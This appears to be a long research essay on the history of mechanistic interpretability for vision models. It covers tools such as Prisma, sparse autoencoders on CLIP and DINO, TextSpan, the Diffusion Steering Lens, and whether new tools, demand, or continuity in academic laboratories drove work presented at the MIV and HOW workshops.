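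Joseph spent the summer of 2024 at MATS, studying SAEs on vision models, and then joined the video generation team at FAIR, the Meta laboratory that had released DINO, as a visiting researcher. The workshop proposal later listed her with the team working on JEPA, a family of models that learn by predicting the representation of a hidden part of an image or video. Prisma already supported a video transformer in March, before she joined Meta, so Meta can't have prompted the library's work on video.

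She described the move in *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability*, where she wrote that SAE research was "basically born" on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two linked websites for discussing AI safety. FAIR was known for its work on images and video and had its own tradition of interpretability research. She found a few researchers there who followed mechanistic interpretability closely, but most were unfamiliar with it. Her move was controversial at MATS and caused several lively debates.

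Meta was building the kind of model that was supposed to create demand for interpretability, yet most of the researchers she met there did not know the methods. She seems to have brought the interest with her from the safety community. Her account is one visitor's impression of a large laboratory, and unfamiliarity with the methods doesn't mean that nobody there wanted to understand the models. Still, it suggests that demand came more from people already interested in interpretability who noticed the new models than from the people who built them.

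Joseph described herself as "pretty bearish" on prioritising research on language models over research on other kinds of data, and said that FAIR shared this view. But she had doubts about the methods she was bringing with her. Her post includes an SAE latent from TinyCLIP that responds to pictures of pie, and she pointed out that it might not affect whether the model recognises a pie. She also wrote that there was too little evidence that SAE latents were better than neurons for interpreting and steering a model.

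Her post also suggests that multimodal models could have drawn researchers back by making image networks easier to label. A method called TextSpan uses CLIP's shared vectors for pictures and phrases to describe an attention head in words. The researcher records the head's output on many images, then searches a bank of phrases for the one whose vector accounts for the most variation in those outputs. The researcher then repeats the search on the variation that remains. This produces a short list of phrases for each head without hand labeling.

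Researchers can also apply these labels to models trained without captions, such as DINO. They train a small network called an adapter to translate DINO's vectors into CLIP's, which can be compared with phrases, but the translation also imports CLIP's biases. Joseph and her colleagues had less success asking a vision-language model to describe neurons directly. They gave GPT-4o pictures with the relevant areas highlighted. The correct description was branches in the background, but GPT-4o named the faces and bodies of birds, a rabbit's face and a dog's body.

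### Was the work "crucial"?

The commenter who wanted the field to prove its methods first also objected to Joseph's 2024 post calling it "crucial" to branch out into images. The commenter compared this to insisting that research on building fusion power plants must not be limited to the United States. The commenter's point was that many countries may eventually need such plants, but the main obstacle is getting fusion to work.

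The comparison holds only if images and text pose the same basic problem. The commenter agreed that researchers should check whether other kinds of data add obstacles. Images do add some. For example, clean pairs for activation patching are hard to find, and Prisma's SAEs need hundreds of latents for each patch. These obstacles are a reason to study images separately, but they don't address the complaint that the methods had yet to prove useful anywhere.

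One reader replied that interpretability research exists to explain models, and that it had already explained in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt. Others doubted that anyone had fully explained it. A sceptic added that if the aim is to detect dangerous behaviour in future systems, interpretability methods should already beat other methods on comparable problems.

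Another commenter defended work on images because it might teach lessons that are harder to learn from text. Image models can be impressive while small. The image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, is much smaller than a language model of comparable ability, so there is less to interpret. With images, researchers also sometimes know the exact right answer, whereas nobody knows the ideal score for every possible next word in a sentence. An image autoencoder should return the picture it received, and a network that has learned a three-dimensional scene can be checked against the computer model of that scene.

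This commenter also suspected that language only seems easy to interpret. Researchers tend to pick a concept that already has a name, such as the indirect object of a sentence, and look for the circuit that handles it. They may miss useful features that have no name. People have far fewer ready-made concepts for the contents of a picture, so researchers who study image generators would have to learn to deal with unnamed features, and could then apply that skill to language.

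Joseph conceded much of the first commenter's point, but she went further than the second. She suggested that language might be the special case, because people have already divided the world into words, and that methods developed for other data could be more general. She wrote, citing Chomsky and Wittgenstein, that this was why the subject excited her personally. In her announcement, on a forum for AI safety, she had justified the work by pointing to new models and the needs of safety. Both reasons may be sincere, but the personal one did not depend on the release of multimodal models that year.

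### What should follow if demand came first

Unlike the tools account, the demand account predicts that research on vision models will increase after major multimodal releases, whether or not a new library is available. It also predicts that groups will return without shared code, writing their own or adapting whatever they have. Palit and colleagues did this when they built their tracing tool for BLIP, more than six months before the Prisma post.

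The dates alone may not show whether demand or better tools brought researchers back, because the models, the SAE results and the new software all arrived within about a year. Which models researchers chose to study could be more informative. If demand mattered more, they should have moved towards models that answer questions about pictures or generate video, even where software support was poor, rather than towards the models that the libraries covered best. DINO had library support and public SAEs but attracted far less public attention than Gemini or Sora, so a surge of work on it after the Prisma release would be hard to explain by excitement about new products. Better tools would be an equally poor explanation for a surge of work on open video generators before any library supported them.

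## The case that academic vision laboratories never stopped

Many researchers may never have stopped studying the insides of vision models. Olah's team and a few others in industry moved to language models, while university groups continued to work on vision networks. By 2025 these groups had adopted a new name and a common meeting. If this is right, there was much less to rebuild than the tools account and the demand account imply, since both assume that researchers left vision models and later came back.

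The best evidence is the reading list in the workshop organisers' proposal on Manifund. It has at least two entries for every year from 2021 to 2024, when interpretability research was moving to language. At least eleven of the 21 entries have an author from the groups of Antonio Torralba at MIT, David Bau at Northeastern or Alexei Efros at Berkeley. The organisers chose the entries to make a case for their workshop, so the list doesn't measure how much research there was in any year, but it does show that some continued throughout.

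### From labelled neurons to an automated experimenter

Three years before the Circuits thread, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, developed a way to label the units of a convolutional network automatically. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of image positions. They marked the regions where the unit passed that level and compared them with the labelled regions for 1,197 concepts. The score for unit k and concept c is the intersection over union,

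IoU(k, c) = pixels in both regions / pixels in either region,

with both counts added up over the whole collection. They called a unit a detector for a concept if the score was above 0.04.

A unit needs little overlap with a labelled object to count as a detector for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit's regions cover 10,000 pixels, the labelled lamps cover 8,000, and the two overlap by 700. Dividing the overlap by the total area covered gives 700 / 17,300 ≈ 0.0405, so the unit counts as a lamp detector although it misses more than nine-tenths of the lamps' area. Bau and colleagues reported that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. They also had people judge the labels for units that people could interpret. In the last convolutional layer of a network trained to recognise places, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels,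 compared with 91 per cent of descriptions written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent.

They then tested whether it made sense to label single units. They replaced the 256 units of that last layer with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation that the next layer could undo exactly, so the network lost no information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. Single units were therefore much easier to interpret than arbitrary combinations of them, contrary to an earlier finding. The researchers ran this experiment before mechanistic interpretability had a name, and whether neurons are the right unit of analysis is still a central question in the field.

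They also had public money. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the work, lists among its funders the National Science Foundation and an explainable-AI programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

The next landmark on the organisers' list came from industry. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues described neurons in OpenAI's CLIP that respond to one subject in many forms, including a Spider-Man neuron. Ideas passed in both directions between industry and universities. Goh and colleagues cited *Network Dissection*, and the university researchers Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau followed up in 2022 with a study on separating written words from visual concepts in CLIP.

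A year later, *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reported similar neurons in transformers trained only on text. By modulating these neurons, the researchers could remove a concept from the model's caption for an image. They presented the work at a workshop of the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV) that year, so vision researchers already had somewhere to present such results before MIV.

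In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Amil Dravid, Yossi Gandelsman, Efros and Assaf Shocher looked for units that different networks share. They used eight models, including a DINO vision transformer, a version of CLIP and three image generators. They ran 1,600 pictures made by a generator through the other models. They then calculated the correlation between each unit in the generator and each unit in another model, across all pictures and positions. They kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five closest matches.

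The method typically found about 50 shared concepts, including noses, contours and the colour red. It needs no labels, so it also found shading and skin tone, whereas Bau and colleagues could find only the concepts labelled in Broden. The result supports the Circuits claim that similar features form in different networks, at least for the few dozen concepts that passed the filter. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) extends the search to larger vision models and to language models of up to 14 billion parameters.

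Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, automated the experiments as well as the labelling. Their agent, MAIA, is a vision-language model with tools for finding the photographs that activate a neuron most, generating or editing pictures, and measuring the neuron's response to them. If a neuron seems to respond to bow ties, for example, MAIA can edit the tie out of a photograph and check whether the activation falls. Some of MAIA's creators later built on its interface for *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), replacing the original GPT-4 vision model with newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

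### Splitting CLIP's image vector into parts

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, took apart the vector that CLIP computes for a whole image. CLIP gets this vector by applying a linear map P to the final CLS token. The CLS token is a sum of its starting value and the layers' outputs, so the image vector is also a sum:

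M(I) = P · start + Σ P · (attention outputs) + Σ P · (MLP outputs),

taken over all layers. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, which the researchers handled separately.) Each attention output is in turn a sum over heads and tokens. The contribution of token i through head h in layer l is

c(i, l, h) = P · W · A(CLS, i) · v(i),

where A(CLS, i) is the weight that the head gives to token i, v(i) is that token's value vector and W is the head's output map. Adding up c over all tokens gives the contribution of one head, and adding it up over all layers and heads gives the contribution of one patch. All these vectors are in the space that CLIP uses for both pictures and captions, so a researcher can compare any of them with a sentence.

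To find which terms matter, the researchers first replaced all the MLP terms with their averages over ImageNet's validation images and had CLIP classify the images by choosing the best-matching caption. In the large model, CLIP-L/14, accuracy fell only from 75.25 to 74.12 per cent. They could also replace the terms from every attention layer except the last four with little loss. The earlier layers still matter because the later ones use their output, but they add little directly to the final vector. The last four layers have 64 heads in total, so with 257 tokens there are 64 × 257 = 16,448 contributions left to explain for each image.

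To label the heads, the researchers developed TextSpan, the search for descriptive phrases that Joseph later wrote about. They had ChatGPT write 3,498 candidate sentences for it. TextSpan first projects the sentences' vectors onto the space spanned by a head's outputs. In each round, it takes the dot product of every sentence vector with the head's output for every image and chooses the sentence whose dot products vary most across images. It then removes that sentence's direction from the head's outputs and from the other sentence vectors.

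An invented example shows why the removal step is needed. Suppose a head's outputs for four images are (4, 1), (4, −1), (−4, 1) and (−4, −1), and the candidates are "a red photo" at (1, 0), "a crimson photo" at (0.8, 0.6) and "a striped photo" at (0, 1). The variances of the outputs along these directions are 16, 10.6 and 1, so the algorithm picks "red". If it then took the candidate with the next-highest variance, it would pick "crimson", which adds almost nothing to "red". Removing the "red" direction leaves outputs of (0, 1) or (0, −1), shrinks "crimson" to (0, 0.6) and leaves "striped" at (0, 1). The variances for "crimson" and "striped" are now 0.36 and 1, so the algorithm picks "striped".

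Some heads in CLIP-L/14 had recognisable roles. The top sentences for one head were "Image with six subjects" and "Image with four people", so the researchers named it a counting head. Others specialised in colours, textures, letters or shapes, and one in places such as the Arizona desert and Rio de Janeiro. The researchers then replaced each late head's output with its projection onto the 60 sentences chosen for that head, and replaced everything else with its average. CLIP still classified 72.77 per cent of the images correctly. This shows that the sentences together capture most of what the late heads contribute, but not that each label is right.

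The Waterbirds dataset contains images of water birds and land birds against water or land backgrounds, and models tend to classify the bird by its background. The researchers read the labels, picked out the heads that dealt with location and replaced their contributions with averages. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background the model handled worst. As a control, they did the same with ten random heads and reported the best of five attempts.

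| Model | Original accuracy, worst group | Random heads removed | Location heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% |
| CLIP-L/14 | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% |
| CLIP-H/14 | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% |

CLIP-L/14 improved by 25 points, but 10 of those points also appeared with random heads. For CLIP-B/16, random heads gave more than half of the improvement. The labels still helped in all three models, by 5 to 15 points over the control. In CLIP-H/14, accuracy on the worst group remained below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two kinds of bird.

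Gandelsman and colleagues also added up the contributions for each image patch to show which parts of a picture match a phrase. On 4,276 photographs with outlines of the main object, the resulting maps correctly classified 75.2 per cent of pixels as object or background, compared with 70.3 per cent for the best of six existing methods. They noted that not every head had a clear role and that they had measured only direct contributions, so they could not say how early layers influence later ones.

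The group published its own code about five months before Joseph announced Prisma, so the method did not depend on it. The method drew partly on language-model research. Gandelsman and colleagues took the split into heads from Elhage and colleagues, and they cited a 2023 paper by Steinhardt, Nanda and others for averaging out components. But the labelling step, TextSpan, has no close equivalent in the standard toolkit for language models. The logit lens, which is part of that toolkit, scores single words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, while TextSpan searches for whole sentences. It can do this because CLIP represents pictures and captions in a shared space.

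### The people behind the workshop

According to the biographies on Manifund, every one of MIV's eight organisers except Shechtman belonged to one of four research groups. Rott Shaham and Materzyńska worked in Torralba's laboratory, Gandelsman and Dravid were Efros's doctoral students, and Gandikota was Bau's. Khakzar worked with Torr, a fellow organiser. Torralba and Bau were two of the five invited speakers, and Efros agreed to join a panel.

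The groups were also connected. Bau earned his doctorate at MIT and wrote *Network Dissection* with Torralba. Materzyńska worked with Torr during her master's degree, and Gandelsman did his master's with Michal Irani, another speaker. Joseph, who taught the tutorial, was outside this circle, although she and Gandelsman were both visiting researchers at Meta.

According to the proposal, Bau was also leading the effort to create NDIF, the shared service covered in the workshop's second year. Some of the infrastructure therefore came from laboratories that had kept working on vision, so the laboratories' continuity and the shared tools partly overlap as explanations.

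### Older meetings on explainable vision

Vision researchers also had meetings on explainability before MIV. XAI4CV held its fourth edition at CVPR in 2025, the same conference as the first MIV. A second series, eXCV, started at ECCV in 2024 (eXCV Workshop, 2025) and continued at ICCV in Honolulu on 19 October 2025.

The eXCV organisers came mostly from German and French institutions, such as the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, TU Darmstadt and Sorbonne University, rather than from the four groups behind MIV. In eXCV Workshop's *Explainable Computer Vision* (2025), they listed mechanistic interpretability as one of twelve topics, alongside feature visualization and maps of the pixels that influenced an answer. They also invited criticism of their own field and complained that researchers don't define "explainability" consistently. Their speakers included Thomas Fel, who wrote the Overcomplete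 library, and Hila Chefer, first author of a paper on MIV's reading list.

These workshops strengthen the case that many people were still trying to explain vision models, but much of their work wasn't mechanistic interpretability. The Computer Vision Foundation (CVF) collection *The 4th Explainable AI for Computer Vision (XAI4CV) Workshop* (2025) contains twelve papers, on subjects such as detecting Alzheimer's disease and correcting people's posture. Neither circuits nor sparse autoencoders appear in any of the titles. One of the five papers in CVF's *Explainable Computer Vision* (eXCV) collection (2025) has "mechanistic interpretability" in its title.

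### What "mechanistic" means

If the same people had been doing similar work for years, they may have changed its name more than its content. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) make a related argument about language research in *Mechanistic?*, which distinguishes four uses of the word "mechanistic". In the strictest sense, a study must identify causes inside the network that lead from its input to its output. In a looser technical sense, any study of a model's internals qualifies. The word can also refer to work by a particular community, many of whose members came to the subject through concern about AI safety, or to interpretability research in general.

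Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Nanda's guide to the field classed activation patching as mechanistic but did not apply that label to the paper he credited with introducing it. They also cite a post by Jacob Andreas, one of MAIA's creators, who wrote that the difference seemed to be "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network". They argue that established language researchers adopted the "mechanistic" label because the newer community had energy, students and money, including millions of dollars in grants from charities linked to effective altruism.

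The vision workshop fits part of this description. Its organisers put *Network Dissection* on a reading list for mechanistic interpretability, although the paper came out three years before Olah first used that term publicly in 2020. But there is little sign that money led them to adopt the term, since they had planned the workshop without counting on Nanda's small grant.

Saphra and Wiegreffe's history also counts against simple continuity in vision, because they see the mechanistic approach as new to that field, whereas in language it continued what researchers were already doing. They write that Olah chose the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most for an answer and were then the dominant method in vision. They may understate how much vision researchers knew about individual units by then, although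 labelling a unit does not explain how the network uses it.

### New methods in the same laboratories

The fact that the same people kept working therefore does not show that the same methods continued. Bau and colleagues measured what a unit responds to, and the Rosetta researchers measured which units respond alike, but neither result shows what the network does with those responses. MAIA edits pictures to test what makes a neuron respond, but these edits do not test the neuron's effect on the rest of the network. The experiments on captions and on Waterbirds did change activations or contributions and observe the model's answer. Even there, Gandelsman and colleagues left out the effects of one layer on the next, which a researcher needs to trace a circuit.

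Such causal work on vision transformers was rare before 2024, and so were sparse autoencoders. None of the 21 titles on the MIV reading list mentions circuits or sparse autoencoders, but six of the 25 workshop papers have sparse autoencoders in their titles. The organisers arranged the list by topic and may have left out recent technical work, but the difference suggests that a method from language research had changed research in this area.

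The explainability workshops also changed, a little later. At the fifth XAI4CV, in June 2026, two of the fourteen papers in the proceedings were about transcoders, sparse networks that approximate a layer's computation. The organisers also offered a tutorial on training a sparse autoencoder on CLIP and using it to find and correct biases. One organiser, Sukrut Rao, had also helped to organise eXCV in 2025. His group trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP before Prisma released its pretrained weights, so at least one academic vision group adopted the method without them.

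By October 2026, researchers were combining the older and newer methods. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses the MAIA agent to label the latents of a sparse autoencoder, and gives it 25 rounds of experiments before asking for its conclusion.

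## Whether the tools came first and whether researchers used them

The three accounts imply different publication dates. If missing software held vision researchers back, papers should follow the release of a usable library and come mostly from its users. If demand brought researchers back, papers should follow the multimodal releases and the success of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on language, regardless of what code was available. If university laboratories never stopped working on vision, papers should appear throughout the period.

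| Date | Multimodal models and language research | Tools and weights for vision | Vision papers and meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | LLaVA, GPT-4V, Gemini | First Prisma project page | *Rosetta Neurons* |
| August 2023 | | Tracing tool for BLIP | Palit and colleagues on BLIP |
| October 2023 | Anthropic's SAE for a one-layer language model | Code for splitting up CLIP's image vector | Gandelsman and colleagues on CLIP |
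| Winter 2023–24 | Sora, Claude 3 | | Fry and Rao's group train SAEs on CLIP |
| March 2024 | | Prisma 0.1.4 and its announcement | |
| June–July 2024 | OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 | First SAEs from Joseph and Daujotas; NNsight paper | SAEs for InceptionV1; general workshop in Vienna |
| October 2024 | | CLIP-Scope | SAEs for radiology reports |
| December 2024 | | | PatchSAE |
| February 2025 | | Ohio State's SAEs | Four papers on SAEs for vision |
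| April 2025 | | Prisma paper on its library and SAE suite | Diffusion Steering Lens; steering CLIP with SAEs |
| June 2025 | | | MIV workshop |
| December 2025 | | | Residual replacement model at NeurIPS |
| June 2026 | | | HOW workshop |

Four groups had studied the internals of BLIP or CLIP before Joseph announced Prisma on 13 March 2024, and two of them had already trained SAEs. This rules out the strongest version of the tools account. Prisma's origins in 2023 don't change that conclusion. Joseph's undated package page, *Vision Transformer (ViT) Prisma Library*, listed activation caching, patching and the attention viewer as still in progress. The security company Snyk dates version 0.1.4 to 10 March 2024, three days before the announcement.

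The dates fit better with a weaker claim, that the tools let many more people join the field. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites eight earlier studies that applied SAEs to vision models. Rao's group presented one at ECCV in 2024. The other seven came out between December 2024 and April 2025, nine to thirteen months after the Prisma announcement, which is about how long a project might take.

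But only one of the eight came from Prisma's developers. At least two others came from groups with their own shared libraries, saev at Ohio State and Overcomplete at Harvard. OSU NLP Group keeps a public list of projects that train SAEs on vision models and asks readers to report missing ones. Several groups were building tools and doing research with them at the same time, so it is hard to say whether the tools or the research came first. The same seven papers also followed OpenAI's work on GPT-4 by six to ten months, so their timing fits the demand account just as well.

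The multimodal releases are even less useful as a test because they came so often from 2023 onwards that almost any paper would have followed one within a few months. The papers from 2023 support the continuity account, but it does not explain why so many SAE papers appeared in early 2025.

### The 22 workshop papers

The proceedings of the two vision workshops allow a different test because they show what researchers chose to study once the tools existed. The following count covers the 11 papers in each of CVPR's collections for MIV and HOW, and classifies each paper only by the kind of model named in its title. CLIP counts as a vision transformer, although some early versions were convolutional. The titles don't name the software used, so the count can't show what share of papers used Prisma, another library or published SAEs.

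| Model named in the title | MIV 2025 | HOW 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, including CLIP and DINO | 3 | 4 |
| Convolutional networks | 3 | 1 |
| Image generators | 1 | 1 |
| Vision-language or other multimodal models | 2 | 1 |
| No kind of model named | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 11 | 11 |

Prisma's developers listed only vision and video transformers as supported in April 2025. Judging by their titles, three of the 11 MIV papers are about convolutional networks and one is about Stable Diffusion, so at most seven could have run their main model in Prisma. For HOW the limit is nine, unless Prisma has since added diffusion transformers. The true numbers may be far lower.

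The choice of models gives little support to the idea that new products determined what researchers studied. Only five of the 22 titles name image generators or multimodal models, while four name convolutional networks, the usual subject before 2021. One of the four is about InceptionV1, the network Olah's team studied. Matthew Bozoukov used SAEs to examine how its parallel branches specialise, a year after Liv Gorton had used them to find curve detectors that Olah's team had missed. Both applied a method from language-model research to the field's oldest example, for which Prisma's hooks were no use.

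Among the proceedings papers, two MIV titles and one HOW title mention SAEs. Among all accepted papers, six MIV titles and two HOW titles do. At MIV, SAEs therefore appeared more often in the titles of papers outside the proceedings (four of 14) than in those inside (two of 11). Titles don't always show which method a paper uses. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* might sound like an SAE paper, but Kim and colleagues cite it among other ways of discovering concepts.

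Other terms from the language toolkit, including "ablations" and "residual stream", appear in both years. According to one HOW title, zero-ablation overstates how much DINO models depend on the content of their registers, which are extra tokens that don't correspond to any image patch. Older interests were also more visible in 2026, when four titles referred to attribution, explanation or explainability, compared with none in 2025.

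Joseph is an author of one of the 11 MIV proceedings papers. Neither she nor any of the three core contributors she named in 2024 is an author of a HOW proceedings paper, so any use of Prisma in those papers would be by outsiders. Wei-Lun Chao, who worked on the Ohio State SAEs, has a paper in the HOW collection, but its title is about counterfactual images.

A footer in the Prisma paper places it in the MIV proceedings, but CVPR's list does not include it. The footer may be left over from a template or an earlier plan. CVPR's list is the more reliable record of what CVPR published, so the paper is best described as a workshop paper outside the proceedings.

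### The Diffusion Steering Lens

*Decoding Vision Transformers* (Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) has the clearest connection to Prisma of the MIV proceedings papers, and is about a weakness of the logit lens. When Joseph used this method to apply a classifier's last step to image patches, she could describe the patches only with the classifier's 1,000 labels. The 2025 paper's method turns internal vectors into pictures instead.

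Researchers used Kandinsky 2.2, an image generator that contains a large CLIP vision transformer with 48 blocks and 16 attention heads per block. Kandinsky's decoder draws a picture from the vector that CLIP produces. Diffusion Lens, which Toker and colleagues had developed for text encoders, takes the residual stream from a middle layer, applies the model's final rescaling step and gives the result to the decoder. When the method was applied to CLIP, the pictures began to resemble the input photograph at around layer 30. The method worked poorly for single attention heads, many of which produced similar pictures that had little to do with the photograph.

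The Diffusion Steering Lens isolates what one head contributes directly. The researchers run CLIP on a photograph and on random noise. If x is the head's output for the photograph and x* its output for the noise, they set the output in the noise run to

x_new = x* + α (x − x*).

With α = 1 this is ordinary activation patching, since x_new equals x. They used α = 100. If one number in the output is 0.3 for the photograph and 0.2 for the noise, it becomes 0.2 + 100 × 0.1 = 10.2. They then held every later attention head and MLP at its value from the noise run, so the change could not affect them. The head's contribution could reach the end only through the residual stream, and the decoder turned what arrived there into an image.

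Takatsuki and colleagues tested the pictures by removing heads from CLIP. When they removed heads one at a time, removing those whose pictures resembled the input tended to change CLIP's output more. Removing some of these heads had little effect, perhaps because other components made up for the loss. They then pasted an object, such as a flower, onto ImageNet photographs and asked a vision-language model whether each head's picture clearly showed the object. Removing the heads for which the model answered "yes" moved CLIP's output back towards its output for the original photograph, and did so more than removing the same number of other heads at random. Choosing heads by the model's answers gave a result close to that of choosing them by their measured effect on the output.

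The pictures therefore contain information about what the heads do, but the evidence comes from eight ImageNet photographs. Using a value a hundred times the normal difference may also push the model into states it never reaches by itself. Takatsuki and colleagues acknowledge that steering may alter the content and that the decoder can add to it. The method also needs a generator built around the model, so it does not yet work for DINO.

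It is harder to say whether this counts as use of Prisma. The researchers cite the library and thank its contributors for their support, but they published their code in a separate repository and do not say that it runs on Prisma. Joseph is the second author, and the other three worked in Japan. They may have learned from Prisma's notebooks, taken code from the library or just had help from Joseph. A search for programs that load the library would miss what they learned from the notebooks and any help from Joseph. This is a general problem with counting users, because people can learn a method from a tutorial and then write their own code.

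### Steering CLIP with sparse autoencoders

The connection is closer in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, which Joseph wrote with two other core contributors to Prisma, as well as Gandelsman and five others. Their recipe for training SAEs on CLIP-B/32 matches the one for Prisma's published suite, so the two sets very probably come from the same effort.

The researchers wanted to know how precisely a latent can control CLIP's answer. They compared each image with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, which gave a probability for every word, then set one latent to a high value at every patch and measured how the probabilities changed. Their steerability score is based on the squares of these changes. If a latent moves all the probability to n words in equal shares, the score is

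n × (1/n)² = 1/n.

A latent that selects one word scores 1, and one that spreads the probability over ten words scores 0.1. The threshold for calling a latent steerable was 0.1. Of 12,000 latents sampled from the last layer, 1,322 passed. About 100 of those moved all the probability to a single concept, such as dragons.

The researchers sampled a quarter of the latents and a quarter of the neurons in the last layer. They reported that the latents gave access to about 550 words and the neurons to about 50. The sample contained 12,288 latents but only 192 neurons, a quarter of the 768 numbers in the residual stream. That is about one word for every 22 latents, compared with one for every four neurons. The latents gave access to more words because there were 64 times as many of them to choose from. The researchers noted that the proportion of steerable units was similar in both.

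They also used the SAEs to defend CLIP against typographic attacks, in which somebody writes a misleading word such as "tiger" on an object. They found 495 latents related to written text, and setting these to zero raised accuracy on three benchmarks from 66 to 72 per cent, 63 to 67 per cent and 54 to 79 per cent. It lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 0.7 percentage points. The best earlier defence did better on two of the three benchmarks, scoring 73, 66 and 83 per cent. The two defences work on different parts of CLIP, and together they scored 73, 67 and 88 per cent.

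The gain on Waterbirds was smaller. Suppressing latents for the background raised accuracy on the worst group from 22.4 to 24.6 per cent, or to 36.6 per cent if the researchers accepted losses of up to four points in other groups. Gandelsman and colleagues had gained between 6 and 25 points by removing whole attention heads, without using an SAE. They used other versions of CLIP, so the results are only loosely comparable, but the comparison is no evidence that SAEs were the better tool for this task.

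The study shows that Prisma's developers could do useful research with their own SAEs. It is weak evidence that releasing the SAEs changed the field, because the team would have needed to train them for this project anyway. Even a paper by outside researchers who relied entirely on Prisma would leave a similar doubt, since they might have done the same experiment with PyTorch hooks a few weeks later. To resolve this doubt, researchers would have to say what they had planned before they found the library.

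### Groups that trained their own

There is little evidence that people unconnected to Prisma used it. The Harvard developers of Overcomplete recommend Prisma for recording activations, which suggests that they found it useful. The volunteer who used it for research on adversarial attacks had also written parts of it. GitHub stars and download counts would not prove wider use, because people can star a project without running it and automated systems inflate download counts.

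A group might train new SAEs because the ones that are free to download don't cover the models or layers it needs. In a study from outside the workshops, Kim and colleagues at Yonsei University in South Korea wanted to follow a vision transformer's computation from the first layer to the last. They needed an SAE for each of 11 layers in three models: a standard ImageNet classifier, CLIP-B/16 and DINOv2. Prisma's suite covered other versions of CLIP and DINO, and the Ohio State group had only one SAE each for CLIP-B/16 and DINOv2. Kim and colleagues trained their own. Each SAE took about 12 to 14 hours on a single graphics card, or roughly 400 to 460 hours for all 33. They cite Joseph's steering paper but not Prisma.

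Their residual replacement model describes the residual stream at each layer by its SAE latents, plus an error term for whatever the SAE misses. It then links latents in neighbouring layers. The importance of a link from latent u to a later latent d is

I(u → d) = (effect of d on the class score) × (effect of u on d) × (u − u′),

where u′ is the typical value of u. Derivatives supply the two effects, which is much quicker than patching every pair. With invented numbers, suppose u is 3 above its typical value, each unit of u adds 0.5 to d, and each unit of d adds 2 to the score for "Granny Smith". The link's importance is then 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. Starting from the most important latents in the last layer, the researchers trace the strongest links backwards until they reach the first.

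For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit begins with latents for green. Latents for round shapes appear at layer 6, latents for round fruit at layer 8, and a latent specific to Granny Smiths at layer 9. The researchers also found curve detectors built from line detectors, much as in InceptionV1. This is some of the best evidence for the old Circuits claim that similar features form in different networks, because a vision transformer's design is very different from InceptionV1's.

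The researchers checked the circuits by keeping only the selected units and measuring how much of the class score remained, averaged over circuits of different sizes.

| Units kept | ImageNet classifier | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected latents | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Selected neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Random latents | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |

The circuits can also help correct mistakes. The classifier associated freight cars with graffiti, and the researchers found a graffiti latent in the circuit and removed it. They also removed one misleading latent in each of six other categories. They then measured how well the model distinguished real examples from pictures with only the misleading feature. The average score over the seven categories rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect, while overall accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points.

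The method stays simple by averaging each latent over all tokens, so it can't show how information moves from a patch to the CLS token. It also captures the roles of the attention and MLP layers only indirectly. A researcher studying those layers would need hooks like Prisma's.

The second study, *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), strengthens or weakens SAE latents in CLIP to improve classification without labelled examples. Its main experiments use CLIP-B/32 and CLIP-B/16. The researchers then extended the method to CLIP-L/14, training a separate SAE with 10,240 latents for each dataset. Accuracy rose on all three datasets tested. A general SAE trained on ImageNet, like those in Prisma's suite, is a poor substitute for one trained on the dataset being studied. Joseph's team also needed dataset-specific SAEs, and trained extra ones on CelebA and Waterbirds for the steering paper.

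Kim and colleagues don't seem to have saved time by taking settings from published SAEs. They wrote that there was no consensus on how many latents a vision transformer needs or how many should be active, and they ran their own sweep to find out.

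## Whether shared tools narrowed the questions asked

Several groups trained their own SAEs instead of using Prisma's, but researchers with less time or money may have used whatever was available. If enough of them did, the tools influenced what the field studied as well as how fast it worked.

A student who wants to know how vision models represent texture has to choose a model, the units to study, and what to replace those units with when she removes them. Prisma already has hooks and SAEs for CLIP-B/32, but for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, she would have to work out where to place hooks and then spend hours training an SAE. If many students choose CLIP-B/32 to save that time, research will concentrate on it even if none of them thinks it is the most interesting model.

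Researchers who study the same model can check each other's results, as they once did with InceptionV1. But they also risk mistaking a quirk of one model, dataset or method for a fact about vision models in general.

### CLIP, DINO and ImageNet

The public SAEs for vision cluster around CLIP. The collections from Fry, Daujotas, CLIP-Scope, the Ohio State group and Prisma all cover a version of it, and the last two also cover a DINO model. Without a similar count of research papers, it is unclear how far the wider literature follows this pattern.

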